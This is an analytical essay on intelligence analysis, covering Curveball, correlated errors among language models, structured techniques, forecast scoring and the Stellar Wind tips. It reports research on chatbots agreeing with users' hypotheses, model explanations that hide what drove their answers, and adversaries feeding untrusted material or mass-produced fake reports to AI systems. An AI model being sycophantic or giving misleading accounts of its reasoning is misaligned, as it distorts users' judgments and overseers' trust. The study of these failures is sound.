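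The October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about mobile laboratories. Besides Curveball there were three, with one report each. One was another asylum seeker, who recanted a year later. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again that July. The commission published very little about the remaining source. Several foreign services had also judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but at least one of them was receiving reports from Curveball himself, so its opinion was based partly on his own account.

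The commission observed that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic in the President's Daily Brief looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and treats them as independent. Their combined ratio is nearly 14,000, enough to raise a probability of 10 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. More reports from one man can expose contradictions or supply details to check, but their combined strength as evidence is limited by how likely he would be to tell this story if it were false.

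Circular reporting, in which one source's claim returns by several routes, explains only part of the failure. Curveball and the exile group's source were separate people, and the CIA later found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball. Their errors may still have had a common cause, since both probably knew what Western interviewers hoped to hear. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to win permanent asylum. Analysts who already believed in the weapons also accepted reports that fit that belief, and explained away the wall that contradicted Curveball's account as a possible Iraqi deception.

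On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the laboratories. Nobody had told him of the doubts. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, said they had not heard of them either, but Prados finds this hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998 when, by his account, he witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall in the satellite image. That image was a better test than any of the supporting reports because a defector's motives could not affect it.

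The CIA had three reports from a foreign service that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, but all three went back to forged documents. The US embassy in Rome received copies of the documents in October 2002, but CIA analysts did not examine them for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgery at once when it examined them. One document dated a meeting to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

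### How AI can multiply a source

An AI system can turn one interview into a translation, a summary, a database entry and a paragraph in a draft assessment, each with its own title and date. If a second system searches the files, an analyst may receive all four as separate results. Clerks and analysts could always create such duplicates by hand, but software can do it in seconds and at every desk. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens inside intelligence agencies.

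Open sources have a similar problem. The essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* argues that AI systems that gather information and act on it must take in untrusted material to be useful, which lets an adversary supply what they observe. To fake a sighting of launchers, someone could have a model write it up as 50 local news items in different words. Analysts have often spotted copying by looking for repeated phrases, but that method works poorly when a model can easily reword each item.

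Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that fabricators may use AI. Curveball's technical detail was some evidence that he had worked on a weapons programme, because an outsider would have found it hard to invent. Such detail is weaker evidence if a chatbot can supply it. Mulligan also recommends using AI to validate human sources. Software could plausibly speed up the work of comparing 100 reports with satellite images and travel records.

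### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Agencies may also use one model to check another. This check is most useful if the models make different mistakes, and researchers have measured whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

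In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An analyst makes a similar decision when checking whether a report supports a judgment. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

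Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the majority. But the result was similar on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. Panels of people seemed to be about twice as independent as the models, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers without tracking individuals.

A standard formula converts such results into a number of independent votes. If n models have an average correlation of r between their errors, their votes are worth:

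n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to newer models, which chose the better of two responses in 400 test cases.

| Panel | Models | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
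| Kohli: seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

These figures measure how much the errors overlap, and a panel with more independent votes isn't always more accurate. The three models from different companies were right 93.3 per cent of the time by majority vote, and the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 per cent.

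Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will be wrong together. If both have the same error rate p, it reduces to:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each had an error rate of 8 per cent and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, close to the figures for the three leading models, both would be wrong on 4.8 per cent of items, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. On a question with two possible answers, one model's answer would be right 92 per cent of the time. Agreement from a second model would raise that to about 99 per cent if the errors were independent, but only to about 95 per cent at this correlation, which is still a useful gain.

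Combining models can't help with a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. This was more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 per cent.

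### Handling an AI like a human source

Some former intelligence officers think their profession already has a method for using unreliable advisers. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears argue that organisations should treat an AI system like a human source who must keep proving reliable. Two of them had handled well-placed sources who reported accurately for months, then began to fill gaps with guesses their handlers wanted to hear.

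The former officers recommend choosing a model by its record on the specific task, learning where its answers tend to contain invented details, and asking what assumptions its conclusion depends on and what would change that conclusion. They also advise users to save each prompt, record which parts of the answer they checked, and check later whether the answer was right. If a developer updates a model, users should test it again as a new source. As for motives, the former officers point out that developers train models on human ratings, which reward agreeable answers. In Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, estimates moved toward what the user hoped to show, which is consistent with that concern.

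A model is much easier to test than a spy. The CIA could not question Curveball before the war, but it can give a model thousands of questions with known answers and score the results. The questions should concern events after the model's training ended. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), the most advanced models seemed 35.8 per cent better than small ones at predicting events, but the gap shrank to 8.9 per cent on questions whose answers could not have been in any model's training data.

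Analysts can also check models for shared errors when nobody knows the answer. Gorbett and colleagues presented 15 models with a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that accept both statements must share an error. On the worst dataset, 37 per cent of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were false. The method can't detect models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

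The comparison with a spy is weakest when an agency uses many copies of a model. The copies have all had the same training, unlike human informants, who have had different lives. If the model tends to mistake fuel trucks for launchers, its copies can make that mistake at every airfield on the same morning. Rewording the question doesn't provide independent confirmation either. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the possible answers, the correlation between models hardly changed. Telling the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

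A model's explanation may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, and human sources give false reasons too. Still, an analyst should treat the explanation as a list of claims to check, because it comes from the same system as the answer and may share its errors.

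### Using several different models

There is only weak evidence that using models from different companies guards against the errors that copies of one model share. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. The joint error rate depends heavily on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate checker can help more than one from a different company.

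Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap, as the last row of the table shows, but the weak models add errors of their own. On a test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

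A better way of combining answers may help. Douven used 160 past questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models' forecasts. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model's, though less accurate than a prediction market's. Kohli gained little from weighting models by their accuracy, perhaps because Kohli's models chose labels while Douven's gave probabilities, which contain more information. An agency needs a set of cases with trusted answers to find out what works for its own questions.

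Using several models is probably most useful for finding doubtful cases. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 90.9 per cent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1 per cent when they didn't. An agency could have people review the disputed cases first, and also check a sample of the unanimous ones, because errors shared by all the models would otherwise go unnoticed.

Using different models does not protect against a false source. If three models had been given Curveball's interviews, all three could have summarised his false story accurately. Checking the story required information he had not supplied, such as the image of the wall. Missile-warning crews likewise look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

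### Tracing reports to their origins

Analysts can test whether reports are independent by tracing each one back to a person, a sensor or an original document. Reports with the same origin count as one. Analysts then need to ask what could make the remaining origins wrong together, such as a decoy, a shared motive or the same software. If one model both labelled the airfield image and interpreted the intercepted order, a flaw in the model could make both findings wrong, even though the image and the intercept are separate.

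Analysts can't always trace a report to its origin. Intelligence services hide their sources from one another, so two allies may unknowingly pass on the same defector's story. News sites often don't say where they learned something. Such reports are still evidence, but an analyst can estimate the chance that they share an origin and reduce their combined weight, as in the calculation that lowered 88 per cent to 69.

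The record also has to let analysts trace forward from a discredited source to everything that relied on it. In 2002 analysts had to remember that the DIA had declared the exile group's source a fabricator, because the notice was not attached to his report. The DIA later began attaching such notices electronically, but in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to find which finished products had used a given source. An AI summary that leaves out the source makes this tracing harder, since a notice attached to the original report won't reach someone who has only the summary.

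## Confidence, accuracy and the effect of analytic standards

An analyst with ten reports about an airfield will usually feel more confident than one with two, even if all ten came from the same truck driver. Experiments suggest that extra information can also make people more confident than they should be when it is genuinely new.

### More information, more confidence

The psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts from a typical form chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want to predict a race. Slovic gave them those facts for 40 past races, with the horses and races disguised. They predicted the leading finishers in each race four times, with more information each time, and stated how confident they were.

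Intelligence analysts know the experiment in Slovic's unpublished 1973 manuscript mainly from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer, a CIA veteran, reports in the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* that average accuracy was the same at all four levels of information. Three handicappers got worse as they learned more, two improved and three did not change. All eight became steadily more confident. With five facts their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but with more they were overconfident.

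Eight handicappers is a small sample. They had also picked the most useful facts first, so the later ones were bound to add less. But they evidently expected the later facts to help, and on average those facts didn't.

Stuart Oskamp ran a similar test in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). His 32 participants, some of them clinical psychologists and most of the others psychology students, read a man's life history in four instalments and answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him after each one. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

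Heuer argues that most new information either adds detail about factors the analyst already considers or concerns factors that have little influence on the judgment. Both kinds make a conclusion seem better supported without making it more accurate. Accuracy improves when analysts get more accurate information about a factor that matters or better understand which factors matter.

This suggests that the benefit of more leads depends on the task. Heuer's example of a task driven by data is judging whether a military division is ready for combat. Analysts largely agree on how to do that, so a tool that finds missing maintenance records should make their judgments more accurate. Predicting what a government intends depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions as on the data, and reading a thousand more reports with the same wrong assumptions may only make the analyst more confident.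 Heuer also cites research on medical diagnosis in which students who stressed collecting information thoroughly were less accurate than average. Forming hypotheses early seemed to make the search for information more efficient.

### Authoritative text and agreeable chatbots

In the essay on generative AI as a "cognitive technology", Pfaff argues that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, especially when short of time. Models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Pfaff warns that when analysts pass these on in confident, well-organised prose, colleagues may believe that somebody understands the subject when nobody does. The argument is plausible, but Pfaff offers no experiment to support it.

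In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a related danger, that chatbots tend to agree with their users. In a version of a classic puzzle, 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

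Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow. A sequence like 2-8-14 can. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
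| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm whatever they believed. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of that group found the rule.

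Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample. Suppose 100 analysts each think some vehicles are 60 per cent likely to be launchers and 40 per cent likely to be fuel trucks. Sixty tell an AI system that they suspect launchers, and 40 tell it that they suspect fuel trucks. If the system keeps showing each analyst examples that would be typical if that analyst were right, the 60 will become nearly certain of launchers and the 40 nearly certain of fuel trucks. The group's average belief in launchers will still be 60 per cent, whatever the vehicles are.

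The experiment was more about the choice of examples than the fluency of the text, so it supports Pfaff's argument only indirectly. But it may be more worrying for intelligence work, because the examples were all true. A search tool that never invents anything can still mislead an analyst by returning the reports that best fit the question.

A five-minute puzzle is very different from a judgment about a foreign army, and developers have since replaced the model. The confidence figures may also not be strictly comparable, because 16 per cent of the random group gave no final rating, against 2 per cent of the group that received confirming sequences. Still, the results suggest that, as a precaution, an analyst who suspects launchers could ask for a random sample of images of launcher-sized vehicles at airfields, as well as the images that look most like launchers. Random examples helped more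 people in this experiment than deliberately contrary ones did.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite explanation. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They drop items that fit every hypothesis equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and judge the one with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

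The table applies the method to the three vehicles at the airfield. Each cell gives a rating, followed in brackets by an illustrative probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true.

| Evidence | Launchers | Fuel trucks | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles are as long as launchers | 1 (90%) | 1 (90%) | 1 (90%) |
| Intercepted order sends a missile unit there | 2 (50%) | −1 (1%) | 1 (20%) |
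| Radio signals resemble a missile unit's | 2 (60%) | −1 (2%) | 1 (10%) |
| Vehicles stand uncovered in daylight | −1 (20%) | 1 (80%) | 2 (90%) |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **0** |

The grid usefully shows that the vehicles' length doesn't help separate the hypotheses, and it makes the analyst consider decoys. But its scoring rule ranks decoys first, because nothing counts against them. Almost any evidence can fit a hypothesis of deception, so a method that counts only contrary evidence will tend to favour it.

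Suppose 80 per cent of such vehicles at airfields like this one are fuel trucks, 15 per cent are launchers and 5 per cent are decoys. If the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, Bayes' rule puts the probability of launchers at about 90 per cent and the probability of decoys at about 9 per cent. ACH gives a different answer because it uses neither the base rates nor the strength of the evidence in favour of launchers.

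In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) criticise the scoring rule for the same reason. They suggest that the rule may come from misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy of science. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but one conflicting report rarely disproves a claim about a particular country's weapons.

### Testing the method on analysts

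Mandel, Dhami and their colleagues ran one of the few randomised tests of ACH on working analysts. The participants were 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job, half of whom received half a day of ACH training. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The correct answer, by Bayes' rule, was a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, a 31 per cent chance that he belonged to the Dengo, and much lower chances for the other two.

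ACH made little difference to accuracy. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that 36 per cent of the trained analysts and 33 per cent of the untrained ones chose the right tribe. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Only 12 per cent of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52 per cent of the untrained ones.

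Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the same analysts gave. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. The trained analysts were much better at rating which characteristics were useful, but those who did this best were not noticeably more accurate.

The two papers describe the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other, and with 25 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Only five of the trained analysts followed the ACH rule of counting just the negative evidence, and 16 of the untrained ones drew a grid on their own, so the experiment didn't compare ACH as designed with no method at all. Defenders of ACH could add that the method is meant for problems with liars or missing reports, and the task had neither. Dhami and colleagues reply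 that they see no reason for a method to work better on hard problems than on a tidy one, but this also needs testing.

Later studies have also given ACH little support. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found that ACH did not make people's probability judgments more coherent when sources varied in reliability. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that people were less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of relying on supporting evidence, when the grid listed hypotheses down the side instead of across the top. In a second study, most of the Dutch military analysts tested did not show the bias, so ACH may address a bias that many analysts don't have.

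A simple arithmetic correction worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each British analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent total 120, so each would be reduced by five points. This cut the average error by 35 per cent, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging the answers of only three analysts gave most of the additional gain.

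Part of that improvement is less impressive because averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. Averages move towards the middle, and none of the correct probabilities was extreme. But averaging the analysts' estimates also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not. An agency could make both adjustments after analysts have finished, without retraining anyone.

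### Scoring reports and forecasts

ACH is only one technique, and ICD 203 does not require it. The directive's own standards also raise the questions of whether reviewers can agree that a report meets them and whether reports that meet them are more accurate.

Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues studied the first problem in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen trained raters used a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to assess 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but groups' average scores were reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each report and expected real reports to be harder to judge. If they are right, whether a single reviewer decides that a draft meets the standards depends a good deal on who the reviewer is.

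There is little evidence on the second problem. No public study seems to have compared the accuracy of reports that follow ICD 203 closely with that of reports that don't. The best-known test of forecasts in real intelligence reports comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts against events and found that the analysts were very good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't.

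The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and the gap was larger for forecasts that mattered more to policy. Perhaps analysts hedge most when a mistake would be most embarrassing. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of the bias by making the probabilities more extreme. If events that an office rates at 70 per cent happen 85 per cent of the time, a reader should treat its 70 per cent forecasts as 85 per cent.

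Slovic's handicappers, by contrast, were overconfident. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, report that researchers almost universally advise clinicians to temper their confidence. The same advice would have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because they were already underconfident. An agency can learn which error its own analysts make only by checking their forecasts against outcomes, and it needs to do this before telling them to be more or less sure. Good average accuracy also doesn't prove that analysts can foresee rare events, since a forecaster who always predicts that no war will break out this month will usually be right.

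### How AI could help analysts meet stricter standards

People often apply demanding methods badly because the work is slow and tedious. Of the 25 British analysts trained in ACH, only one applied the rating scale consistently to every item of evidence. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who rated consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who rated inconsistently. These samples are very small, but they suggest that consistency might matter more than the choice of method. Software can apply a scoring rule consistently to thousands of items, and it can use Bayes' rule instead of counting negative ratings.

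An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief on modernising analytic tradecraft makes a broader version of this case. Testing a conclusion against its rivals has always been slow and laborious, but AI tools can now do it "at scale". Under the essay's proposals, such tools would follow common rules and have the tradecraft standards built in. Analysts would have to record the data an AI system used, their prompts and their reasons for choosing the model. Dashboards and maps would have to show uncertainty, because a polished image can make weak intelligence look certain.

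AI could also make it much easier to check judgments against events. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building a system to do this, proposes that analysts record every judgment as structured data, including how far they trusted each source and how much weight they gave it. Nobody could revise the entry later. When the outcome became known, the system would give the judgment a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

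The practitioners' claim that this is the first time anyone could measure analytic accuracy is too strong, because Mandel and Barnes did so with Canadian reports in 2014, although they had to extract the forecasts from the reports afterwards. If analysts record each judgment with its reasons, an agency can also trace a mistake to a particular source or assumption. The practitioners acknowledge that recording judgments does not by itself make them more accurate, and that their system does not yet have a long track record.

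More judgments would make the scores more informative. Suppose an analyst's "80 per cent" forecasts come true only 60 per cent of the time. Over ten forecasts, the analyst has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight right and looking well calibrated. Over 100 independent forecasts, the chance of getting at least 80 right is well below one in 1,000. An analyst who writes a few major assessments a year may never reach 100 forecasts, but one who logs several small predictions a week could reach that number within a year.

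Scores can also mislead when the thing being forecast is rare. In the search of 100,000 sites, of which 20 had launchers, someone who gave every site a 0.02 per cent chance would get an almost perfect average Brier score of 0.0002 without finding any launchers. So an agency should compare each analyst with a forecast based only on the base rate, and examine the rare cases separately. Scores can mislead, too, when a warning changes what happens. If a commander moves aircraft because of a warning and the enemy then calls off the attack, a simple scoring system will record a false alarm.

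An agency could score AI forecasts in the same way, and much faster, by giving every model the same questions. Results so far are encouraging but mixed. Even combined, the models in Douven's test fell short of a prediction market. Results also depend heavily on the type of test. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and contrasted two of them. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. In the other, models had to sort raw reports, investigate them and write up the results, and none met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex attackers. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but a high score on short questions is still weak evidence of how good a model's finished reports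 will be.

Palmieri and colleagues also found that more than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. That system's rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

### When compliance becomes easy to produce

The essay in The Cipher Brief that calls for using AI to test hypotheses at scale also warns that tradecraft can become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise disconnected from the agencies' mission. Drafting software could make this worse.

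Suppose that 90 per cent of sound drafts and 30 per cent of weak ones contain a proper-looking discussion of alternative hypotheses. A reviewer who starts with even odds that a draft is sound should raise the probability to 75 per cent on seeing such a discussion. If software puts one in 99 per cent of sound drafts and 95 per cent of weak ones, the reviewer should raise the probability only to 51 per cent.

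Something similar happened with a scoring guide in a recent benchmark. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, used AI to remove the conclusions from 988 documents by experts, such as accident reports, company analyses and scientific papers. They then asked 15 language models to propose hypotheses worth investigating and to support each one. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria, including how well the evidence supported the hypotheses and how distinct the hypotheses were. It also compared answers in pairs and chose the better one.

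Nearly everything scored well on the criteria, with 95 to 98 per cent of scores in the three scientific fields at 4 or higher. Pairwise comparisons separated the models much more clearly, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with that of human experts. The two methods sometimes disagreed sharply. The hypotheses taken from the experts' own documents ranked first of 31 entries on the criteria but eighth in the comparisons, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, ranked 13th on the criteria but 23rd in the comparisons.

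The scoring guide for ICD 203 may not fail in the same way, because human reviewers may be harsher than a model. But this result suggests that reviewers could learn more by comparing two drafts on the same question than by checking each against a list. Neither method measures accuracy. The judge in this benchmark assessed whether hypotheses were well grounded and useful, not whether they were true.

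Zhong and colleagues also tested whether analytic techniques help models. In a second round, the models could choose from 12 techniques, including ACH, adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts that Heuer co-wrote. The researchers rated every model on a scale like the one used in chess, and about 345 points separated the best and worst entries. With the techniques, nine models improved and six got worse, but eight of the 15 moved by fewer than 10 points. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and won 21 per cent of its comparisons, up from 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points and won 57 per cent, down from 72 per cent.

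The effect of the techniques differed between fields, which the overall averages don't show. In finance, computer failures and accident investigation, where the task called for several rival explanations, 11 of the 15 models did better on average with the techniques. In the three scientific fields, where each model had to give a single hypothesis, 12 did worse. This makes some sense because the techniques are meant for comparing explanations, and intelligence problems are usually more like accident investigations. All these models now have successors, so the pattern may matter more than the individual scores.

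The researchers read some of the models' working and found cases in which a model had considered several good explanations but left most of them out of its answer. This is a reason to keep the working as well as the finished draft, since someone who read only the draft would miss those explanations.

Pfaff makes a similar proposal. Analysts would separate AI contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used, while agencies would keep audit logs and investigate judgments that went wrong. Pfaff also wants agencies to require dissent and structured techniques that keep human thinking central. The records are likely to be more useful than these requirements, because software can write a dissent as easily as an assessment, but reviewers can use a log to check whether anyone changed the draft in response.

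Reviewers can also test a draft directly by removing the evidence it cites as most important and running the analysis again. If that evidence is an intercepted order, for example, and the probability does not fall without it, the conclusion did not really depend on the order.

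## What happens when leads outrun the capacity to check them

Tracing a report to its origin, or rerunning an analysis without its main evidence, takes time, and every agency has a limited number of people who can do it. An agency's checking capacity is the number of leads that its people or trusted tools can properly verify in a given time. When leads exceed that capacity, someone has to choose which ones to check, and that choice sets a standard of evidence even if nobody intended it to.

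### Triage and the effective threshold

Suppose an office can check 200 leads a week, and its written rule is to check any lead with at least a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a normal week it receives 20 strong leads, each with a 20 per cent chance, 80 medium leads with a 5 per cent chance and 100 weak leads with a 1 per cent chance. It checks them all and finds, on average, 9 real threats.

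New software then brings in five times as many leads of each kind, but the office can still check only 200. If it starts with the best, it checks all 100 strong leads and 100 of the 400 medium ones. The written threshold is still 1 per cent, but the effective threshold is now 5 per cent, because that is the chance that the weakest lead it checks is real. The effective threshold depends on the number of leads and staff, regardless of how much harm a missed threat would do.

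The table compares this with a week in which the software adds only weak leads. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth.

| Leads in a week | Real threats among them | Found, best leads first | Found, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, before the software | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000, five times as many of each kind | 45 | 25 | 9 |
| 1,000, with 800 extra weak leads | 17 | 9 | About 3 |

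More leads help only if the office can rank them. If it checks them in order of arrival, five times as many leads of the same quality produce no extra discoveries, and adding 800 weak leads cuts discoveries by almost two-thirds. An adversary could cause that drop on purpose by sending in plausible false tips, which language models make easy to write.

Keeping the unchecked leads in a queue only postpones the choice. With 1,000 leads arriving each week and 200 leaving, the queue would reach 41,600 after a year, and a lead added at the end would wait four years.

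An agency can rank leads better if it considers how serious each threat is and how long each check takes, as well as how probable the threat is. A 5 per cent lead that takes ten minutes to check yields 0.3 real threats per hour of work, while a 20 per cent lead that takes two hours yields 0.1. The effective threshold also shows what extra staff would achieve. In the second row, a second team of the same size would find about 10 more threats a week. An agency that recorded the strength of the weakest leads it checked could compare that figure with its written rule, and then change either the rule or the staffing.

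### Stellar Wind

The FBI faced this problem after September 11. On 4 October 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some calls and emails without warrants. The agency could also collect in bulk metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. In this programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, NSA analysts looked for American phone numbers and email addresses connected to suspected terrorists and sent them to the FBI as "tippers".

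The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives a detailed account. The government later released it with many passages blacked out, including the number of tips. Most of the tips were phone numbers, and the vast majority were at best one or two steps removed from a number or address that a suspected terrorist was thought to use.

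FBI headquarters sent the tips to field offices without revealing where they came from. Offices had to investigate "action" leads but could decide whether to pursue "discretionary" ones. In the first few weeks, every phone number became an action lead. Later, about half the leads sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices were action leads, although the NSA had given what seems to have been its top rating to only 5 per cent of its metadata leads.

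Agents searched databases for each number and sometimes interviewed the subscriber. Several of the suspicious foreign calls to Seattle had come from shops where people without a phone at home paid to use one. A suspected terrorist may have used the same phones, as the NSA believed, but relatives of people in Seattle had used them too.

Some FBI agents complained that a tip didn't give them enough grounds to open a national security investigation. In October 2003, the attorney general's new guidelines created a lighter inquiry, the "threat assessment", that agents could carry out without opening an investigation. NWAonline attributes the change to the agents' discomfort with the tips. If so, the supply of leads helped lower the FBI's written standard for an inquiry. None of the agents the inspector general's office interviewed could recall a threat assessment of one of these tips leading to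 an investigation.

Supervisors in the two field offices were the most critical. One said that the tips couldn't be ranked because they didn't show how often two numbers had been in contact or who else used the foreign phone. Another said that very few would have been priorities without the programme's special status, and that he was not free to rank them as he thought best. In effect, headquarters had ranked the leads by their source rather than by how strong they were.

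### What the 1.2 per cent measured

The best-known figure about Stellar Wind is that 1.2 per cent of its tips made a "significant" contribution. NWAonline dates the tips to 2001–04 and the study that produced the figure to 2004, while Gant News dates the tips to 2001–05.

The inspector general's review supports the later date. In 2004 the FBI's general counsel asked two managers about the programme's value, but this produced no written assessment, partly because field offices didn't yet have to report what became of the tips. The 1.2 per cent figure comes from a one-week FBI study in January 2006 of a random sample of tips from October 2001 to December 2005.

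About 30 analysts looked up what had happened to each tip. They counted it as significant if it led to one of three results:

- the identification of a terrorist
- the deportation of a suspected terrorist from the United States
- the recruitment of an informant who could report on terrorists

Opening an investigation wasn't enough for a tip to count as significant. One of the analysts said they adopted this strict definition because they had only a week. But some of the tips they counted concerned people the FBI was already investigating, so not all were new discoveries.

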